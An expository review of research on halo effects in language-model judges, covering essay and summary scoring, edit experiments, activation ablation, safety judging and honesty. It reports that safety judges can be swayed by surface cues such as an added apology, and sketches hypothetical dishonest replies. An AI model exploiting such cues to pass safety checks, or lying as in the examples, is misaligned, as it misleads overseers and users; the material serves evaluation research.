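Desai and colleagues tested the influence of the scoring method using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They predicted how similarly two benchmarks would rank the models from whether the benchmarks measured the same concept and whether they used the same kind of scoring. When they classified scoring only as judge-based or not, the coefficient was 0.53 for a shared scoring method and −0.06 for a shared concept. A bias common to the judges would produce this result. But judges score free-form answers, and models may behave differently when they write freely than when they pick an option. Several of the judge-scored benchmarks also measure refusal, so the effects of method and concept are hard to separate.

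In at least one study, judges rating single answers clearly scored different criteria differently. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) had two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the same four qualities on which the older G-Eval judges did poorly. It measured how closely each judge's scores for different qualities matched, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha averaged 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5.

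Those values rule out identical scores, but they are weaker evidence against halo than they seem, because Krippendorff's alpha also falls when one criterion gets higher marks than another. If a judge always scored fluency exactly one point above coherence, the two scores would correlate perfectly. But if each set of scores had a standard deviation of half a point, the standard alpha for numerical scores would be 0.

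## Do judges show more halo than people rating the same texts?

Language model judges don't seem to show more halo than trained people who grade the same essays, but the best comparison so far is not robust enough to settle the question. In a fair test, people and judges score the same texts on the same criteria. The true covariance between the criteria is then the same for both groups, so any difference in how strongly each group's scores correlate across criteria must come from halo or noise in the ratings.

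### An audit of twelve essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection that includes separate scores from two trained raters. One model scored only the ENEM essays because its provider withdrew it partway through the study. Each judge scored each essay it was given three times, and gave all of an ENEM essay's competency scores in one response.

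Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli pre-registered the study's hypotheses and analyses, including the hypothesis that judges would show more halo than trained people. The ENEM essays could not be used to measure halo in people because each comes with a single set of scores and no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli therefore took the human figures from two of the four ASAP essay sets, numbers 7 and 8, whose raters had scored several traits of each essay.

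### How residual halo works

Sunkavalli measured halo with a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. Severity is a rater's general tendency to give low marks. In a simplified form, the model is:

log(chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = essay quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

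The last term allows some steps on the scale to be harder to reach than others. The model estimates every term from all the raters' scores together, then calculates the expected score from each rater.

Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10, and a judge usually marks one point lower than the average rater. Structure is half a point easier than grammar, and vocabulary is half a point harder.

| Criterion | Expected score | Judge's score | Residual |
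|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Structure | 5.5 | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Vocabulary | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |

The residuals are what the model leaves unexplained. Here they are all positive, so the judge gave this essay extra credit on every criterion relative to the other raters. Residual halo is the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria across many essays. It is near zero if extra credit for grammar is unrelated to extra credit for structure, and high if the two usually occur together.

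A model with only one quality per essay removes the correlation that arises because good writers tend to do everything well, but it doesn't remove all true covariance. Grammar and vocabulary may be more closely related to each other than either is to the quality of the argument, and that relationship would remain in the residuals, where it looks like halo. The model also hides any halo that all the raters share, because shared halo raises the estimate of the essay's quality.

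### A result that reversed

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges showed more halo than people. A second comparison, added later, found less halo in the judges than in the people. In that comparison, 11 judges scored the same traits of the same ASAP essays as the human raters, and one Rasch model per essay set covered both groups.

| Comparison | Judges' residual halo | Human raters' residual halo |
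|---|---|---|
| Planned: judges on ENEM, people on ASAP | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Matched, ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Matched, ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The difference between judges and humans only narrowly passed the pre-registered threshold of 0.10. The judges' halo exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, but that figure averages two very different sets. Eight of the 12 judges showed less halo than the raters of set 8.

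In the matched comparison, no judge showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters on either set. Amazon's Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two raters on set 8, and every other judge showed less halo than both.

The judges differed greatly in halo, even when they agreed equally well with people. On the ENEM essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova Pro both correlated at 0.51 with the human total scores, but residual halo was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.38 for Nova Pro. A developer choosing between them by agreement alone would have had no reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

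The human scores that came with the ENEM essays had a residual halo of 0.48, higher than all but one of the judges. That figure is hard to interpret because the markers are anonymous. If a strict marker graded one essay and a lenient marker another, all five scores would be low for the first and high for the second. This difference in strictness would look like halo, because correcting for it requires knowing who marked each essay.

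### Why the comparison is still open

Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and wants a pre-registered repeat on matched essays. A reviewer's objection prompted the matched comparison after the planned result was already known. If the planned comparison had found no excess halo in the judges, perhaps nobody would have asked for another. The halo figures also depend heavily on who else is in the model. For the same two human raters per set, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges.

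A simplified calculation, with plain averages in place of the Rasch model, shows why the other raters matter. Suppose each rater scores four traits, and the rater's own impression of an essay adds a variance of 0.5 to every score while noise adds 1. The rater's true halo correlation is then 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. With only two raters, each rater's impression gets half the weight in the estimate of essay quality, so subtracting that estimate removes much of the halo and leaves a residual correlation of 0.11. With 13 raters, the same halo leaves a residual correlation of 0.31.

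The planned comparison therefore probably understated human halo, because it estimated each essay's quality from just two people's ratings. But the matched comparison may have overstated human halo relative to the judges' halo, because 11 of the 13 raters used to estimate quality were judges. An impression the judges share mostly becomes part of that estimate and disappears from their residuals, while an impression the two people share stays in theirs.

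This can produce a large gap even when both groups have the same amount of halo. Suppose that 0.3 of the impression variance in the example is common to all the judges, or to both people, and 0.2 belongs to the individual rater. If the judges' shared impression is unrelated to the people's, the residual halo is 0.15 for judges and 0.37 for people, which is close to the published figures for set 7. The explanation is less convincing for set 8. There, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.69 with one person's, while the two people's scores correlated with each other at only 0.62, so the people probably didn't share much that the judges missed.

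Halo figures from different studies are comparable only if the essays, criteria and mix of raters all match. Using equal numbers of people and judges would remove one source of bias. Another option is to fit a separate model to each group, as Cong, Hahn and colleagues did (*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 2026) with eight people and 17 judges who rated the same 1,600 news summaries.

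Cong and colleagues measured the average size of the residuals, whether positive or negative, so their results can't show whether a rater's residuals rise and fall together. The results show where each group's scores departed from its own statistical model. On factual consistency, judges' residuals were above their overall median for 74.7% of summaries, compared with 50.8% for people. On coherence, the shares were 34.8% for judges and 57.3% for people. If judges had repeated one impression on all four criteria, their consistency scores would have left small residuals. Large ones could mean that judges score consistency separately, or that they disagree with one another about it.

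### Which people?

The summaries came from SummEval, a public dataset that also supplied the texts for the G-Eval test. Five crowdworkers and three experts rated every text on the same four qualities. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that ratings on different qualities correlated at an average of 0.543 among the crowdworkers and 0.438 among the experts. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.50 would therefore show more halo than the experts but less than the crowdworkers.

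The experts' and crowdworkers' average ratings of the same criterion barely correlated (0.01 to 0.07), even though the crowdworkers agreed well among themselves. The crowdworkers may have been reacting to the article, because their ratings depended on which article was summarised, whereas the experts' ratings depended partly on which system wrote the summary. The experts also had the advantage of revising their ratings after seeing one another's.

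*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* finds that its two judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the expert panel and far more sharply than the crowd panel. But the judges scored each criterion in its own request, while people rated all four. Krippendorff's alpha also falls when one criterion gets lower marks than the others, which may have happened with fluency. The scoring guide asked for text without formatting problems, and every SummEval summary is in lower case. Both judges' fluency scores disagreed with the experts' more than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. A judge that misjudges one criterion can therefore seem better at separating the criteria. The older G-Eval judges appeared to separate them less well than the experts, but that comparison used only averages for whole systems.

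Another kind of test measures how well a rater identifies a text's relative strengths and weaknesses, regardless of its overall level. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 English essays, nearly all by learners, which people had scored overall and on ten aspects such as accuracy and logic. They combined the scores of 12 consistent raters into a reference profile for each essay, then compared three models, including GPT-4.1, with a single rater picked at random for each essay. The models tended to be better at spotting a learner's relative weaknesses, and people were better at spotting relative strengths.

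Halo that raises every score equally doesn't improve results on this test, so the models must have detected something specific to each aspect. People had an advantage because their own scores were part of the reference profile, but they had to give an overall score first, which could have encouraged halo, whereas the models received a separate request for each aspect. Even so, a model's overall score sometimes predicted the human score for an aspect better than the model's own score for that aspect did, so high agreement on an aspect would not have shown that the model had assessed it.

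### Teaching feedback and the choice of five factors

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrast between people and a judge. The judge checks feedback that other language models wrote on students' computer science assignments. It applies 16 criteria covering the content of the feedback, its educational value and three kinds of hallucination, such as a false statement about the student's work. The paper uses "safety" to mean freedom from hallucination, which is closer to accuracy than to harmlessness.

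The human coders' ratings on several criteria were positively correlated, while the judge's ratings on most pairs of criteria were almost uncorrelated. The researchers concluded that people formed a general impression and that the judge applied the criteria more mechanically. But the two sets of ratings covered different texts. Three people labelled 200 pieces of feedback from eight models, and the judge labelled 2,000 pieces from ten models. Differences in the feedback could explain some of the contrast.

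The judge's correlations could also be near zero for reasons other than a lack of halo. The ten models' average content scores ranged only from 91 to 99 out of 100, which left little variation to correlate. The published safety scores imply that only about 4% of the feedback received any hallucination label. A label that applies to 4% of texts can't correlate above 0.20 with one that applies to half of them, however strong the halo. Noise in the judge's labels would lower the correlations further, and on a held-out test set its kappa with the human labels was only 0.315 for content and 0.362 for hallucinations.

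In the factor analysis, safety had a similar structure in people's ratings and the judge's. In both, hallucinations that conflicted with the student's work and those that conflicted with known facts loaded on the same factor, with loadings above 0.89 for people and above 0.76 for the judge. Because the factors are uncorrelated, a loading of 0.89 leaves at most 21% of a label's variance for all the other factors. So even if a general impression linked people's ratings of teaching quality, it probably had little effect on their hallucination labels.

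That similarity is partly a product of the design, because neither set of safety labels was independent of the other kind of rater. Qian and colleagues trained the judge, a version of GPT-4.1, on 100 of the human-labelled examples. The coders could consult hallucination labels and explanations from two other OpenAI models before deciding.

A common rule for choosing the number of factors gives four for people and six for the judge, but the researchers used five for both. With one more factor for people and one fewer for the judge, the two groups should look more alike, so the choice did not favour the judge. The bigger problem is that the researchers rotated the factors with Varimax, which keeps them uncorrelated and tends to spread a general impression across several of them. It can therefore hide halo in either group.

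A third of the criteria in the published loadings, including feedback on a student's working process and on self-regulation, also did not reach 0.30 on any of the judge's factors. Qian and colleagues describe these criteria as more separate in the judge's ratings, but a criterion that the judge scores at random would also have low loadings. Their stability check compared the judge's full dataset with a random 80% of it. The loadings changed by only 0.012 on average, which is unsurprising given the overlap.

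### Helpfulness and harm in generated video

*SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers helpfulness and harmlessness, the two traits of most interest here, but in video rather than text. Crowdworkers compared pairs of videos that models had generated from the same prompt, and chose the more helpful video and the more harmless one. They also labelled each video for 12 kinds of harm. GPT-4o did the same tasks using still frames from the videos.

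GPT-4o agreed with the workers far more often on the harm labels than on the preferences. Its agreement on preferences fell towards the 50% expected by chance as it received more frames. Dai and colleagues suggest that a single frame is often enough to identify harm, while judging which video is more informative requires a sense of movement. The harm labels were also easier to match by chance, because a judge that called every video safe would agree with the workers on the 76% of videos in which they found no harm.

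For prompts that could lead to harmful videos, workers chose one video as more helpful and the other as more harmless in 53.39% of comparisons. If each choice was evenly split between the two videos, that is a correlation of about −0.07. Strong halo would have made such opposite choices rare, unless the traits themselves were strongly opposed, but random choices would also differ half the time. The study reports agreement on each trait but not how often GPT-4o made opposite choices, so it can't show whether the model's preferences overlapped more than people's.

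### From essays to harmful content

The amount of halo measured on essays is a poor guide to the amount on other tasks. The same 11 judges had a median residual halo of 0.19 on one set of English essays and 0.37 on another, so a change of essay task and scoring guide nearly doubled it. Sunkavalli limits the findings to essay scoring in the two collections. The finding that judges differ in how much halo they show is more likely to apply to other tasks.

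Hate speech is closer to the content that safety judges assess. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions that people had already answered about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. After adjustment for each model's general strictness, the models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than people did, but were usually less ready to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally.

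That pattern would fit a smaller halo effect in models, since a person disgusted by a comment might agree with every accusation against it. It would also fit a difference in how people and models understand the word "dehumanise". Four of the nine models also became significantly less likely to give the more hateful answers when the researchers put the genocide question first. All ten questions measure degrees of hatefulness, so the study can't show whether a judge separates harm from the quality of an answer.

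Measuring residual halo on harmful requests would also need a different statistical model. Good essays tend to be good on every criterion, so using one quality score per essay is a reasonable start. Expert instructions for a crime are high in capability and low in harmlessness, so a single quality score would fall in between. Even with a perfect judge, the residuals would then be positive for capability and negative for harmlessness. Halo pushes the two residuals in the same direction, so it could cancel this negative correlation and leave a correlation of zero. Estimating a separate quality for each trait would avoid the problem, but it requires several raters to score every answer on both traits.

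## If only one trait changes, does only its score change?

An experiment can avoid many of the statistical problems in measuring halo. A researcher takes one answer, edits a single trait and has the judge score both versions. If the scores for other traits also change, and the edit didn't affect those traits, the change comes from the judge. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic with people when they varied an instructor's warmth and found that ratings of his accent and appearance changed with it.

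### Why an edit is better evidence than a correlation

Suppose a judge scores three versions of the paracetamol answer for harmlessness and clarity. The scores are invented.

| Version | Harmlessness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, clear prose | 5 | 5 |
| Double dose, clear prose | 2 | 4 |
| Correct dose, muddled prose | 5 | 2 |

Doubling the dose lowers the harmlessness score by three points, as it should. It also lowers the clarity score by one point, even though the prose is just as easy to read. Muddling the prose lowers only the clarity score, so in this judge's scoring, danger affects clarity but not vice versa.

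The correlation between the two columns is −0.19, which doesn't suggest halo. A perfect judge would give the dangerous version 5 for clarity, which would make the correlation −0.50. Halo has therefore raised the correlation, but a researcher who sees only the −0.19 can't know that. The researcher can detect it by comparing the three versions, because they all come from the same answer and so differences between answers can't affect the result. This comparison also cancels out the judge's general strictness and requires only one judge.

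Researchers can easily make a safe answer less capable by cutting useful detail, but changing an answer's safety without changing its capability is much harder. Making an answer to an innocent question dangerous nearly always makes it wrong as well, and removing the dangerous detail from an answer to a harmful request makes it less complete. Researchers have mostly edited other properties, such as grammar or tone. These edits can show a halo effect, but they don't directly test whether a judge confuses safety with capability.

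### How edits go wrong

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. For example, an edit that muddles the prose might cause a reader to mistake a dose, and a lower harmlessness score would then be correct.

Chen and colleagues, who built the surface-only predictors described earlier, also ran an editing experiment that shows how often this happens. Their judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim go further, and others were supposed to change only the wording. Three people checked all 478 edited items without knowing each edit's purpose.

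One early batch contained 46 edits meant only to make sentences longer, but a majority of the annotators found that 67.4% of them also changed how much the sentence claimed. The language model writing the edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Rewriting its instructions three times did not stop this, but an automatic filter for such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

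Other edits changed the claim too little. When the model restated a single observation as a general property, annotators judged that only 58% of the results claimed more than the original. The annotators also disagreed about whether adding a descriptive detail changes a claim, so Chen and colleagues dropped those edits. Without the human check, many of these faulty edits would have counted as mistakes by the judges.

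### A steady score can mean an insensitive judge

A judge that gives every answer a 3 will never show halo, because its scores never change. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both invariance, the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity, the share of relevant edits after which it changes. They prove that neither limits the other, so a judge can have perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

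The researchers tested seven judges, mostly small and fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each judge gave a grade, and the researchers set its cut-off so that at least 90% of the irrelevant edits left its verdict unchanged. At those cut-offs, average invariance was 0.945 but sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%.

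The relevant edits either widened a claim's scope, for example by changing "some" to "all", or increased its strength, for example by removing a condition or a hedge. Strength edits therefore overlap with expressed confidence, which the next section covers. Sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 0.121 with an interval of 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, although for one the gap was only 0.003. However, judges noticed a removed condition, which is a strength edit, more often than they noticed two of the four kinds of scope edit.

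These claims were about science rather than safety, but the same problem applies to safety scores. If a judge's harmlessness score stays the same after an edit to the prose, the judge may be separating the traits, or its score may hardly respond to anything. An experiment on the halo effect also needs to show that the harmlessness score falls when an answer becomes dangerous.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

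In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, such as summaries of conversations. Each edit targeted one aspect of quality. The judges scored every version on 11 criteria, and 40 people checked a sample to establish which criteria each edit should affect. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off for four of the edits.

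| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | No contradiction | No invented content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.09 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Unsupported sentence added | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

Introducing a conflicting fact into a summary lowered all 11 scores by at least 2.5 points. In one example, the original summary recommends a Samsung tablet over an Apple one, and the edited summary recommends the opposite. Both summaries are grammatical, but edits like this lowered the grammar score by an average of 2.78 points, three quarters as much as they lowered the contradiction score. Spelling mistakes had a more limited effect. They lowered the grammar score most, and the coherence score about a third as much.

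Coherence scores largely followed the overall score. Putting the sentences in the wrong order directly damages coherence, but it lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, whereas a conflicting fact lowered it by 2.91. This would happen if GPT-3.5 scored coherence from a general impression of the text. But it did distinguish some traits, since an unsupported sentence lowered the score for invented content by a full point and hardly changed the other scores.

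GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. The judges also overreacted to grammar and contradictions when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, so they probably applied a default standard of quality whatever the criterion. All of these judges are now several generations old.

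### When wrongdoing lowers the grammar score

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested morality and grammar, which are easier to vary independently than safety and capability. They started with 17 sentences describing actions from very immoral to very moral, such as selling fake cancer medication or donating a kidney to a stranger. They then wrote four versions of each sentence, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more. The 68 sentences combine every action with every level of grammar, so a good judge's moral and grammar scores should be unrelated.

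Two groups of 67 people rated the sentences, one for morality and the other for grammar. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.05. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the grammar of the correct sentence about the kidney 8.88 and the grammar of the version with the most errors −7.00. The moral ratings of these two versions were nearly the same.

The language models also rated one quality at a time, in batches of ten sentences. The two sets of ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, correlated at 0.46. It gave −3.77 for grammar to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about funding clean water. Larger open models had a similar problem, with correlations of 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. The closed models did not show this effect.

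A second set of 68 sentences combined the same actions with everyday objects at four price levels. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. The models rated economic value, and this time some closed models were affected too. The table shows how closely each model's grammar and value scores followed the property they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed people's moral ratings.

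| Model | Grammar scores and human grammar ratings | Grammar scores and morality | Value scores and real price | Value scores and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The grammar result is more convincing than the economic value result. Cho and colleagues did not ask people to rate economic value, so they compared the models' ratings with shop prices. The models also had to rate the whole sentence, and some sentences mentioned things with economic value of their own, such as a donated kidney or a batch of fake medicine. Some of the apparent confusion may therefore come from an unclear question. The researchers did rule out some other explanations, including the emotional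 tone of the sentences and the fame of the brands.

Moral content affected grammar and value scores, but grammar and price had almost no effect on moral scores. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with their grammar ratings. This matches the salient-trait model of halo, with morality as the trait that affects every score. If a general impression had shaped the scores, bad grammar should have lowered the moral scores too, unless that impression depended almost entirely on morality.

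However, most of the actions were clearly good or clearly bad, so grammar had little chance to affect the moral scores. Grammar might matter more in borderline cases. The moral contrast also depends on only 17 actions, and testing more models on the same sentences can't show whether other actions would give the same result.

A judge with this bias would give reliable harmlessness scores but mark down the writing in harmful answers. That matters less for a safety test than the opposite bias, in which good writing makes a dangerous answer look safe. But it would make any comparison of how capable models are on sensitive subjects unreliable. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because the judges rated single sentences about a narrator's behaviour rather than a chatbot's answers.

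### Looking inside the models

Cho and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the open models. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good actions, did the same for 48 about bad actions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, an activation vector, is the direction in which the model's activations shift as the text becomes more moral:

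**v** = mean activation for good actions − mean activation for bad actions

A new sentence's position along that direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in **v**. The researchers built vectors for grammar and price the same way. They checked the moral vector on 464 scenarios that people had already rated, and confirmed that none of the vectors tracked unrelated properties such as the size of animals.

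For the 68 sentences that varied in morality and grammar, positions along the two vectors were closely related. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation peaked at 0.75 in layer 21, so that figure overstates the typical relationship across layers. In that layer, a sentence's moral content affected its position on the grammar vector, but its grammar did not affect its position on the moral vector. The relationship between morality and price was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer of the same model and −0.80 in a middle one.

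To test whether the overlap causes the biased scores, the researchers interfered with the moral vector while the model was rating. Ablation removes the part of the activations **h** that lies along a direction. With **u** as the moral vector scaled to length one, the formula is:

**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **u**) **u**

Removing the moral part did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so the researchers subtracted twice as much, which reverses it. As expected, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and human ratings fell, from 0.92 to 0.68. But its grammar and value ratings improved, and the correlation between its value ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties stayed the same. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed a similar pattern.

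This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but how it does so is unclear. Reversing the moral part helped, while simply removing it was unreliable, and Cho and colleagues say they don't know why. If a value score were the true price plus some multiple of the moral part, removing that part would leave the true price, and reversing it would leave an equally large bias in the opposite direction, with no gain in accuracy.

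Safety training is probably not the only cause, because the vectors also overlapped in versions of the models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues suggest that the word "good" contributes to the overlap, because in ordinary text it describes deeds, sentences and products.

### Apologies and empty promises

Some edits change a safety score without any halo effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) collected 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. They showed 11 judges an answer and a copy of it with one small change, and asked which was safer, where the correct verdict was always a tie. They also changed one model's answers in ordinary comparisons between two models and measured how much its win rate changed.

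| Change to the answer | Net wins against the unchanged copy, in points | Shift in win rate against another model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to 97 | −8 to 15 |
| Friendly offer of more help at the end | −17 to 10 | −1 to 2 |
| Invented source | −48 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to 8 | −2 to 0 |

Each range covers all 11 judges. Adding the apology did not change the rest of the answer, including any harmful content, but nine judges usually preferred the copy with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest net figure, at 97 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred answers without the apology.

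The figure of 97 exaggerates the effect of an apology, because even a very slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical answers. The 15-point shift better indicates the effect on a leaderboard, and it is still large enough to reverse the order of two similar models. An answer's position had an even larger effect, shifting one judge's results by 29 points.

The judges were probably treating the apology as a superficial sign of refusal, rather than showing a halo effect from quality. An answer that apologises, says it can't respond and then responds anyway is less coherent than the original, so a halo effect from quality would have made it seem less safe.

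The researchers called the friendly closing their "halo" test, because a good impression of the chatbot's manner might also raise its safety score. The small effect is reassuring, but a closing line hardly changes the quality of an answer. A stronger test would be to make a harmful answer much better written and check whether its safety score rises. Adding an invented source comes closer to this, and it tended to lower the safety score. But a false citation makes misinformation more persuasive, so part of that drop may be justified.

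Judges' agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71%, and the judges that agreed more were not consistently harder to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined three judges with different biases into a panel, which did better than single judges but remained sensitive to apologies. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

Judges can make the opposite mistake when an answer sounds willing. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. An answer that only promises help, such as "Happy to help", is therefore harmless. They had GPT-4o score harmful and harmless answers using four common judging prompts, and checked whether every harmful answer to a request scored higher than the harmless one.

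GPT-4o almost always scored the harmful answers as worse than a refusal, with results of 0.945 to 0.993 out of 1. For empty promises, the results were only 0.086 to 0.632, with ties counted as half a point. One prompt instructed GPT-4o to treat bare agreement as safe, but it still gave such replies an average harm score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o seems to judge safety by surface cues, treating signs of willingness as harm and signs of refusal as safety, whatever the rest of the answer contains. It scored empty promises as unsafe and refusals as safe, although both are equally useless as answers. A halo effect, in which poor quality lowers the safety score, would explain only the first result.

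Yang and colleagues' definition also makes capability part of harm. If only useful answers can be harmful, making a harmful answer less useful should raise its harmlessness score. An experimenter who expected the score to stay the same would mistake the judge's correct scoring for a halo effect. Researchers therefore need to decide, before editing an answer, whether harmlessness depends on what the answer is meant to do or on what someone could do with it.

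### How users and judges rate refusals

Refusals come close to a natural experiment in which only one trait changes. A chatbot can decline for an ethical reason, such as possible harm, or a technical one, such as lacking access to live data. Neither reply does the task, but only the ethical refusal expresses concern for safety.

Users dislike both kinds of refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found that users clearly penalized refusals on ethical grounds in nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The last two columns show how much each kind of refusal lowered a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for its length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of answer it competed against.

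| Rater | Ethical refusals: wins | Technical refusals: wins | Ethical refusals: adjusted effect | Technical refusals: adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 16% | −32 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 27% | −12 points | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 24% | −23 points | −29 points |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, and both judges did the reverse. The raw win rates exaggerate the disagreement, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties than users did. Compared with users, GPT-4o gave technical refusals 11 points more wins but also 13 points more losses. It gave ethical refusals 23 points more wins and one point fewer losses. GPT-4o therefore favoured the ethical refusals, but mostly in comparisons that users had called ties.

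Pasch calls this "moderation bias" but takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. The users were voting on replies to their own prompts, so they had a reason to resent a refusal. The two kinds of refusal also answer different prompts. An ethical refusal may be the best reply to a dangerous request, while a technical one may leave an innocent question unanswered.

The results aren't evidence of a halo effect either, because each judge gave only one overall verdict. A judge could score safety and helpfulness separately and then give safety more weight than users do.

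Judges probably don't confuse the two kinds of refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), GPT-5.5 and people had moderate to high agreement when labelling features of refusals, including the reasons given, on 100 examples. GPT-5.5 is much newer than Pasch's judges, but the result suggests that raters disagree about refusals because they value them differently.

The wording of a refusal matters to people as well. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), earlier research found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to full compliance, on 480 people. Each participant rated eight replies, four after reading an innocent motive for the question and four after reading a malicious one.

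Participants preferred full compliance even when the motive was malicious. Among replies that didn't fully comply, they preferred those that gave general information without usable detail. These replies cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but six reward models undervalued them.

Participants rated how appropriately the chatbot had handled the ethics of the request. Like the ratings for helpfulness and satisfaction, this rating depended mainly on whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and the motive made almost no difference. This could be a human halo effect, in which people who got a satisfying answer also considered it ethical. It could also be a fair assessment of the chatbot, which received only the question and couldn't have known the motive.

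A researcher could test whether judges have a similar bias by changing only the stated reason for a refusal, from technical to ethical, and asking for separate harmlessness and helpfulness scores. Neither version would help the user, so a higher helpfulness score for the ethical refusal would be evidence of a halo effect.

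## Can judges score honesty separately from correctness and confidence?

Honesty is the hardest of the three traits to score from text. A pharmacist with a dosage table can check whether an answer about paracetamol is safe and correct just by reading it. Honesty also depends on what the answering model believed and how sure it was, but a judge usually sees only the reply. It then has to rely on what is visible, such as whether the answer is correct or how confident it sounds.

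### Why the reply is not enough

The table gives an invented example of each combination. The question is again the daily limit for 500mg paracetamol tablets, which is eight.

| | Reply is correct: "Eight" | Reply is incorrect: "Sixteen" |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | The model believes the limit is eight. | The model mistakenly believes the limit is sixteen. |
| **Dishonest** | The model mistakenly believes the limit is sixteen, but understates it because an operator wants to discourage use. | The model believes the limit is eight, but says sixteen to please a user who wants to take more. |

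The two replies in each column are identical, so a judge that sees only the reply must give them the same honesty score. The dishonest but correct reply counts as a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition in the MASK benchmark, because the model believes it is false.

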